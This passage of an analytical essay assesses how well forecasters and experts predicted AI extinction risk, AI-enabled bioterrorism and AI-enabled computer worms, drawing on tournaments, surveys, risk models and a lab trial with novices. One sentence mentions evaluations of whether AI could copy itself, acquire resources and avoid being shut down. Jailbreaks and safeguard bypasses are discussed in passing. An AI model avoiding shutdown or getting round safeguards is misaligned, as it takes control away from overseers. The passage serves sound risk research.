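However, individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, and no evidence that it beat the trend. The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. This makes the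 results less useful as evidence about catastrophes, because someone who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen scores very well on catastrophe questions until a catastrophe occurs.

The institute also compared people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their long-term risk estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The record therefore gives no reason to favor either the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI extinction or the experts' 3%.

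### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Few participants changed their minds about AI during the tournament. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. In comments Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey says the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

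The institute then tried a longer discussion of AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, which ran in April and May 2023. The 11 participants who were very worried about AI were domain experts recommended by members of the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

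The participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
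| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small movement owed little to the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun giving AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4. The two sides are unlikely to have simply misunderstood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so 20% and 0.12% are not typical figures for experts and superforecasters.

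Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the risk roughly tenfold, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

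The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of harms from AI, which included halving the population and making people very unhappy. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

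Forecasts for 2100 alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of what the two sides disagreed about. Their final estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of about 170, though many of the sceptics expected AI to become dangerous eventually. Comparisons between kinds of harm could have the same problem, because if one danger is likely to arrive before the deadline and another after it, the second will look minor however serious it is.

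### Why the catastrophe forecasts cannot be scored

Alexander asks who will have been right if humanity reaches 2100 without an AI extinction, the experts who said 3% or the superforecasters who said about 0.4%. The experts gave this outcome a probability of 97% and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%, so it would favour the superforecasters by 1.03 to 1, which is almost no evidence. For AI catastrophe, where the two estimates are 12% and 2.13%, reaching 2100 without one would favour the superforecasters by about 1.11 to 1.

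Annual forecasts would not help much. Suppose one panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.7% on the first panel's figure and 98.5% on the second's. After n such years in a row, the evidence favours the first panel by a ratio of

(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ

To favour the first panel by 20 to 1, the ratio must reach 20, so

n = ln 20 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 247

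It would take about 247 years without a catastrophe to reach that point. Even if the first panel were right, there would be a 52% chance of at least one catastrophe in that time. A single catastrophe would be much more informative than a quiet year, since it would favour the second panel by 5 to 1. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same for more than two centuries, which is very implausible for anything that depends on AI.

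A proper scoring rule does not solve this problem, because it still needs outcomes to score, and one quiet century is only one outcome.

### Whether near-term accuracy is a fair proxy

The usual fallback is to trust people who do well on questions that resolve soon, which *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* describes as probably unavoidable to some extent. The tournament gives this approach some support. Participants were much more accurate than the public on near-term questions, and there is good reason to distrust the public's answers about extinction too. In one survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for a percentage. It is unknown whether the wording would affect superforecasters or experts as strongly.

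Hardly anyone has tested whether forecasters stay accurate over long periods. The blogger niplav knew of no large collection of resolved forecasts that had been made more than ten years ahead. When Karger and colleagues designed their methods, they acknowledged that questions that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance to existential risk. They suggested choosing early warning signs that are each linked to the distant outcome but have little to do with one another. Many of the 38 resolved questions fall well short of this standard. The price of hydrogen, for example, has very little to do with whether an AI will help somebody start a pandemic.

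The experts forecast the AI questions more accurately, which is some reason to trust their higher estimates of AI risk. Superforecasters who gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance probably also expected dangerous abilities too late. But a faster timetable would not remove most of the disagreement about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or that transforms the economy as much as such AI would) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

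Near-term accuracy may still be a useful guide even though it did not correlate with risk estimates. Thirty-eight questions, many of them easy to answer by assuming no change, measure a person's skill only roughly, which can hide a real relationship. A good record is still a sensible reason to choose one panel member over another who has a bad one. But both groups in this dispute have good records, so we cannot use near-term accuracy to determine which group's probability of catastrophe is closer to the truth.

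More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. AI progress since 2022 already makes the superforecasters' figure look much too low. The new results will show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight, though eight years is still far short of 2100.

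## Biological risk: expert surveys and a laboratory trial that tested them

Researchers can't score a forecast of a deliberate epidemic until long after the score would be useful, but they can test some of the beliefs behind the forecast. One of the most important is that AI will help untrained people do laboratory work. In 2025 a survey and a risk model estimated the danger, and a randomised trial then measured how much AI helped novices.

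### The 2025 survey

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths during 2028. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, think-tank researchers, and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone.

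Participants first estimated a baseline risk, then gave conditional forecasts for thirteen scenarios in which AI had shown some ability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio test that OpenAI also uses. In another set of questions, AI had enabled a share of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
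|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that AI companies keep their best models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and guard against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. It also assumes that major economies require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The institute reports that some other capability scenarios raised the estimated risk about as much as the virology test scenario did, and that the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'.

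The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. An AI that answers virology questions as well as experts do can only advise someone who still has to do the laboratory work. If half of all non-experts can make the virus, most of that obstacle is gone, so the third row should show a much higher risk than the second, but it shows a slightly lower one. The experts seem to have meant "several times the baseline" in both cases, and I would not treat the 1.5% as more precise than that.

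The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median, which indicates how far the median might move with another sample of experts, not how much the experts disagreed. The institute later asked a panel of 77 people about almost the same event, and their answers are a better guide to disagreement. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half spanned a factor of 200. The fivefold rise in the survey is small by comparison. It could still be more reliable than the baseline if people who disagree about the level of risk agree about how much AI would multiply it, but we can't tell from the medians alone whether they do.

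The experts also misjudged when the conditions would be met. Most expected this to happen between 2030 and 2040, and most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. As *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains, the organisers measured the virologists only after seeing the forecasts, so participants had to guess how well both the humans and the AI would do. A second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably been met as well. Forecasters had similarly underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament.

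### A model of the lone attacker

The survey medians do not show where the risk comes from. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks down the risk for one route, an attack by an individual or a group of up to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti, who also worked on the survey, wrote the report for GovAI, a nonprofit research organisation. The report's model defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a lower threshold than the survey's.

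The risk model uses three groups of people and multiplies several factors for each:

annual risk = (sum of A × L × O × R over the three groups) × E

A is the number of people in the group. L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, O is the share of those who could also carry out the rest of the plot without getting caught, and R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%. D is the number of deaths in such an epidemic, about 2.5 million on average.

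The table shows Righetti's central estimates. Where there are two figures, the second assumes that AI has, in a trial, raised the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by at least 10 percentage points, and that it has helped such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

| Factor | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
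|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: could manage the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's tables label O as the share who would be caught. The text calls it a success rate, though, and only that reading comes close to the published results with AI.)

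Without the AI advance, the PhDs contribute 0.60 percentage points to the annual chance of an attack, the graduates 0.16 and everyone else 0.05. The total is 0.81%, and a fifth of that is 0.16%. Righetti's published figure is slightly lower, at 0.15%, because it comes from 100,000 simulations that draw each factor from a range. With the AI advance, the simulated risk is 1.05%, compared with 1.14% from the table.

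A laboratory trial could measure only some of this increase, so the next table breaks it down by changing the factors one step at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI advance | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success doubles and other people's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Twice as many graduates and other people are willing to try | 1.14% |

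The trial in Righetti's scenario would measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the total rise. Righetti reasons that an AI able to help graduates would probably help PhDs too, and that more people might attempt an attack if they knew their chances had improved. Both assumptions are plausible, but the additional attempts alone account for nearly half of the rise, and Righetti lists radicalisation rates among the factors with the weakest evidence.

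The value of E is also uncertain. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%, and the rounding alone raises the final risk by a quarter. Reviewers and interviewees disagreed sharply about the 40% guess, with survey answers clustered at two extremes.

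In Righetti's simulations, the median estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 a year without the AI advance to 14,000 with it. The ranges are very lopsided, running from 146 to 35,000 deaths without the advance and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for products of uncertain factors, the averages would be about four times the medians. A government weighing the cost of safeguards should use the average, because it accounts for the small chance that the risk is enormous.

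#### The reviewers' estimates

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti picked experts whose published views differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended superforecasters who had given good answers in its survey. Each reviewer was asked to spend about five hours on the task. They gave a range for every factor, saw the estimate the model produced from their inputs, and then gave their own overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. They could then revise their answers, as in a Delphi study.

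| Source | Annual risk without the AI advance (90% range) | With it (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |

The reviewers' apparent agreement may be due to anchoring, as Righetti acknowledges, because they had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and estimates before they gave their own. They also disagreed more than the medians suggest. On several factors, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. The ranges were wider for questions further from the laboratory, increasing from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to about a thousand for expected deaths.

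The experts' median estimates are also inconsistent with each other. The median risk tripled with the AI advance, while median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, even though nothing in the scenario would make an epidemic milder. Medians need not be exactly consistent, but this discrepancy is large.

Righetti's 0.15% is smaller than the survey's 0.3%, as expected, because it covers only lone attackers, who are just one of the human causes included in the survey's figure. This is a weak check, because Righetti worked on both projects and used the survey to validate parts of the model.

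#### Which version to use

The web page for GovAI's report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different figures from the full report. On the web page, the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year and $120 billion in damages. In the full report, the risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional deaths, valued at about $100 billion.

The full report is the version to use. It cites work from October 2025, so Righetti cannot have finished it before then, and it derives its figures factor by factor. The web page is undated and gives no derivation. Its percentages are identical to the reviewers' pooled medians in the full report, so it may mix up the two sets of estimates or describe an earlier draft.

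### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested the assumption about novices directly (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

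Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone in a stocked laboratory, with no instructions on method. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the ratio of the two success rates, 0.79, has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. They calculate that, at the 6.6% success rate of the group without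 AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other measures look somewhat better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In an analysis they devised after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit, but the range also includes no effect.

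#### Why a model that beats virologists did not help much

The participants used models at least as good as the one that had matched the top virology team. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice when an answer is wrong. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave incorrect advice. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have helped with a photograph of a failed experiment. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

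Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who had not used AI for the task thought more highly of it than people who had, which may also partly explain the forecasters' errors.

Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discusses its limits in a post for METR (2026). The trial covers only one threat, novices carrying out established laboratory work, and does not show what AI can do for trained scientists. It may also underestimate what novices could do in practice, because people take time to learn how to use new models and outside developers take months to build tools around them. But Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and simplified some tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles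 that the participants did not. The models tested are also long out of date. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to organise, so repeating it for every model release is unrealistic. Righetti proposes running one about every six months.

### How well the forecasters predicted the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the trial's results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports these median forecasts for the share of novices who would finish the core tasks.

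| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert fell between the other two groups. Every group expected AI to help, and every group overestimated the novices.

The whole panel's forecast was more seriously wrong for the AI group than for the internet group. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would have been about 9%, so that forecast may have been roughly right and the low result due to chance. But if the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been only about one in 300. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether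 AI helped slightly or not at all, but strong evidence that the panel expected too much of people using it.

#### Did the superforecasters really do better?

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the results, but the statistical support for ranking the groups is weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the experts, on their forecasts for both the AI group and the internet group. None of the four differences was significant at the 0.05 level. The p-values ranged from 0.065, for the virologists' forecasts of the AI group, to 0.727, for the superforecasters' forecasts of the internet group.

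Parry and colleagues also resampled the panel many times to see whether the order of the groups changed, and they call the order robust. Superforecasters came out lowest, biosecurity experts in the middle and virologists highest in more than 75% of the resamples. "Robust" seems too strong for an order that may not have appeared in up to a quarter of them.

Their scores for individuals are somewhat better evidence. They scored everyone on twelve questions about the trial, and the top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, superforecasters would take ten or more of those 15 places only about 2% of the time. However, the questions all concerned one trial in which novices did badly, so anyone who expected novices to do badly would have scored well on most of them.

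The ranking also depends on whether forecasters are judged on the success rates they predicted or on how much they expected AI to raise them. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The trial's pooled estimate was 1.4. The virologists badly overestimated what untrained people can do in a laboratory, perhaps because the work has become easy for them, but they may have better estimated how much AI helps. Both quantities matter for a risk model like Righetti's.

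### What the result did to forecasts of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked the panel for the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after learning the results of the trial and seeing one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

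The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started at 0.18% and ended at 0.10%. Their lower starting point is little reason to favour the less worried forecasters, because the gap is tiny compared with the spread of opinion. Even these 15 disagreed widely about the risk of an epidemic, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.01% to about 0.7%.

There are good reasons why the panel lowered its outbreak forecast only from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though it had expected five times as many people to succeed with AI. The outbreak question was about 2028, when people would have much better models than those in the trial. It also included accidents and attacks by trained scientists or states, on which a trial of novices has little bearing. In Righetti's model without the AI advance, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the attacks. Parry and colleagues found that the panel cut its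 forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than its forecasts of an outbreak, as one would expect if the panelists saw novices as a small part of the problem.

The forecasters gave higher outbreak forecasts when they imagined better results in a future trial. The median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 1.3% if half of the novices completed the core tasks, which is very close to the 1.25% in the earlier survey for a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Completing the core tasks is not the same as making the virus, but most of the panel thought success at one went closely with success at the other.

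The panel did not expect such a result soon. Its median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure could easily be too low. Similar panels have badly underestimated AI on written tests, and this panel, which had just overestimated AI by a wide margin, may have corrected too far.

### The condition that came true

The more important disagreement between the two surveys is over how much AI has raised the annual risk. The first panel said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists, which it had done by April 2025. After Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, the institute surveyed the later panel, whose median forecast was still 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline. If the two panels' forecasts were consistent, the later figure should have been about five times higher.

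The later panel forecast a slightly broader event, which could include an outbreak that killed fewer than 100,000 people if it caused $1 trillion in damage. That makes the event a little more likely, so the change in definition should have raised the later forecast and doesn't explain the gap between the two.

Different people answered the two surveys. The 1.5% was the experts' median, while the 0.3% came from a panel that was 39% superforecasters, but the superforecasters in the first survey had given similar answers to the experts. Chance doesn't explain the gap either. Three-quarters of the later panel gave 1% or less, which would almost never happen in a random sample of 77 people from a population with a median of 1.5%. The later panel would have to have been less worried about the risk to begin with. If so, a change in a panel's forecast from one year to the next may only reflect a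 change in who was asked, and organisers who want to track risk over time need to keep asking the same people.

A more promising explanation is that the later panel assumed companies and governments would have safeguards in place by 2028. In the first survey, protections on AI models and on orders of genetic material lowered the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, so the two surveys would then agree quite closely. But the later panel's 0.3% would also depend on policies that were far from complete. According to Righetti's report, some suppliers did not screen their orders at all. It would therefore be circular to cite the 0.3% as a reason not to bother with safeguards.

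The first panel may also have read the condition as a sign of much wider progress. Most of its members thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the organisers told them to suppose it had happened by early 2026, they may have pictured a world in which AI in general was advancing alarmingly fast, with laboratory robots, better virus design and governments that were slow to respond. The 1.5% would then be their forecast for that world. AI then passed the test in a world that looked fairly ordinary, and the later panel could see that. On this reading neither panel made a mistake, but a company could not conclude from the fivefold increase that passing the test makes its model five times as dangerous.

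The later panel may have given the test less weight. By the second half of 2025, people had been using o3 for months, and forecasters could reasonably have concluded that answering virology questions was a poor guide to enabling attacks. If they were right, the 1.5% was an overestimate, and the trial result supports this view. But this explanation doesn't fit all of the panel's forecasts, because before the trial its members still expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate. Some members may also not have known that an AI had matched the virologists, in which case their 0.3% was not a response to that news.

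I suspect part of the gap comes from how people answer hypothetical questions. People asked to assume that AI has gained a dangerous ability naturally raise their estimates noticeably. The same thing seems to have happened within the later panel. Its members put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a 2026 trial were to find that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. But before they knew any results, they had expected 27% to succeed with AI in 2025, and they forecast an outbreak risk of 0.3%. They gave less than half the risk when they expected roughly the same success rate than when they were asked to assume it. The comparison is imperfect, since the imagined trial had a lower success rate without AI and the medians may belong to different people. If the effect is real, however, conditional forecasts will tend to exaggerate how much any one ability matters, in any field.

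A fairly inexpensive survey experiment could distinguish between these explanations. An organiser could remind a random half of one panel that AI has already matched the virologists, then ask everyone to estimate the risk of the same event with and without the safeguards they expect. If the reminder raised the forecasts, ignorance of that result would be part of the explanation. If removing the safeguards raised them to around 1.5%, the two surveys would largely agree. If neither made much difference, the original 1.5% was probably not a good estimate of the risk once an AI passed the test.

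## Cyber risk: expert estimates set against past damage

Hackers have already released destructive computer worms, so researchers can compare forecasts of worm damage with a historical record. They can't do this for AI-assisted epidemics, because nobody has caused one yet. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next, so its author doesn't have to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much more damage worms would do if AI made them much easier to create. The estimate counts only economic losses from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data.

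The two most damaging recent worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, both struck in 2017. North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise money. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. Both attackers used hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked that April. Halstead and Righetti call the crucial ingredient an "elite exploit", code that can remotely take control of widely used software without the user doing anything. They argue that writing one is much harder than everything else in making a worm. Individual hackers often released worms that spread widely between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, and seem to have stopped because they could no longer make worms that did.

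### The pilot survey

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts responded, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. In a second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and four experts responded. With only four experts, one person changing their answer can move the expert median a long way. The experts were a convenience sample, chosen because they were available and easy to reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the report.

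Participants received a 16-page briefing that left out Halstead and Righetti's estimates, so they could not anchor on those estimates, as the reviewers of Righetti's biological model could. They also could not discuss and revise their answers, as they would in a Delphi study. Halstead and Righetti say that next time they would share the full report, including their estimates, to make disagreements easier to understand. That would remove the protection against anchoring, which is one of the study's main strengths. They could get the same benefit by showing their estimates only after everyone had given a first answer.

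The survey asked about a baseline with no further improvement in AI, and about a scenario in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits within three months. In this scenario, anyone can download the AI model, and it has no safeguards.

### How the risk model works

The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, it multiplies two probabilities:

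pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the chance that an attacker in the class could make a damaging worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release a worm if able to. The model then combines the classes and multiplies by D, the damage a worm would do:

expected damage = [1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)] × D

The symbol ∏ multiplies the terms for all five classes. Each term is the chance that a class does not attack, so the product is the chance that no class attacks. SaferAI's cyber models are much more detailed and start from AI benchmark scores.

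The superforecasters' median answers for the baseline give a worked example. Capability has two parts here, writing the exploit and doing everything else.

| Attackers | Could write the exploit | Could do the rest | Someone would attack if able | pᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 0.5% | 7% | 99% | 0.03% |
| Teams of ten, such as criminal groups | 25% | 50% | 90% | 11.3% |
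| Teams of 100, such as North Korea's | 70% | 95% | 18% | 12.0% |
| Leading states, such as the US, China and Russia | 95% | 99% | 5% | 4.7% |

The chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 × 0.9997 × 0.8875 × 0.8803 × 0.9530) ≈ 26%

If a worm did $10 billion of damage, the expected damage would be about $2.6 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti instead run simulations that draw each factor from a range. They find that the AI scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm, depending on whose answers they use.

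Very little of that increase can come from the ability the scenario describes. Suppose AI lets 25% of lone professionals write elite exploits and changes nothing else. Using the superforecasters' figures, the chance of an attack by one of them rises to 25% × 7% × 99%, or 1.7%, and the overall chance rises from about 26% to 27%. Even at $50 billion a worm, this adds only about $0.6 billion a year. Using the experts' figures, it adds nothing, because their median estimate of the chance that a lone professional could do the rest of the work is 0%. Respondents who expected a larger increase must have assumed that AI would also help with the other tasks, or help better-resourced attackers. Halstead and Righetti consider the first likely, since writing exploits and writing worms both draw on general coding skill.

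#### The missing number of attackers

The model also depends on the awkward assumption that either everyone in a class is capable or nobody is. Participants estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals. If AI helps 25% of them write exploits and 7% can do the rest, then presumably 1.75% of them, or at least 175 people, could do both. The model instead uses 1.75% as the chance that the whole class can do both.

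This makes an enormous difference. Suppose 100 of these professionals would release a worm if they could, and each has a separate 1.75% chance of being able to. The chance that at least one is both willing and able is

1 − 0.9825¹⁰⁰ ≈ 83%

The model gives an estimate of 1.7%. The estimate would be almost the same with 100 willing hackers as with five, because the chance that at least one is willing is close to 100% in both cases. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in a footnote that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better. Righetti's biological model includes such a factor.

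### Similar totals from different attackers

Halstead and Righetti report that their estimates of expected damage usually agree with those of the two groups to within a factor of ten. The median answers are baseline chances of an attack in a year, and multiplying them as in the worked example gives a less reassuring result.

| Attackers | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
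| Lone hackers, hobbyist or professional | 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Teams of ten | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| Teams of 100 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Leading states | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one attack | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The totals differ by a factor of nine, so they only just agree to within a factor of ten. Some of the agreement on expected damage also came from the method. Halstead and Righetti supplied the figures for D, so the groups could not disagree about how much damage a worm would do. Halstead and Righetti also moved their own estimates towards the respondents' answers where the evidence on capability was ambiguous.

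The experts and superforecasters were much closer to each other on the total risk, but they disagreed about its source. The experts attributed about four-fifths of it to leading states, while the superforecasters attributed about four-fifths to criminal groups and less capable states. Halstead and Righetti found substantial disagreement about the source in the AI scenario too.

A company deciding how to release a model needs to know which group is right. Respondents generally thought refusals and jailbreak protections would mainly hinder less skilled attackers, since more sophisticated ones could get around them. The survey also asked about giving trusted defenders access four months before open release. The median respondent in each group thought either policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but individuals disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that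 four months would be long enough.

### What the record of past worms can show

Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion. From this they calculate about a 13% chance of such a worm each year and expected damage on the order of $1 billion a year. The experts' estimate of 38% would have implied six or seven major worms between 2009 and 2025, while Halstead and Righetti's own estimate of 4% would have implied fewer than one.

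Two events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. Even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about one worm every 70 years to one every two or three years. They were not independent, because both attackers used the same leaked tools, so it may be more accurate to count one dangerous leak in 17 years, which two attackers exploited.

The costs are uncertain as well. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who counted $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight large companies and estimated that their customers lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. Some of that revenue probably went to competitors, so the loss to society may have been smaller. But the study left out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim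 about the cost to the country's economy, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry.

Older records would add more worms, but their damage figures are much less reliable. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. The early worms are more useful as evidence that people are willing to launch destructive attacks. Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine such attacks by individual hackers from 1998 to 2005, which supports their view that many people would release worms again if AI made it easy.

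Past damage is also a poor guide to how bad a worm could be. A researcher found and triggered an off switch in WannaCry about seven hours into the attack, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. A simple projection suggests that if WannaCry had kept spreading at its early pace, it would have done trillions of dollars of damage within another 12 hours. Halstead and Righetti reject that figure because defenders would have responded and the worm would have run out of new computers to infect. They give more weight to scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a worm does $85 billion to $193 billion of damage.

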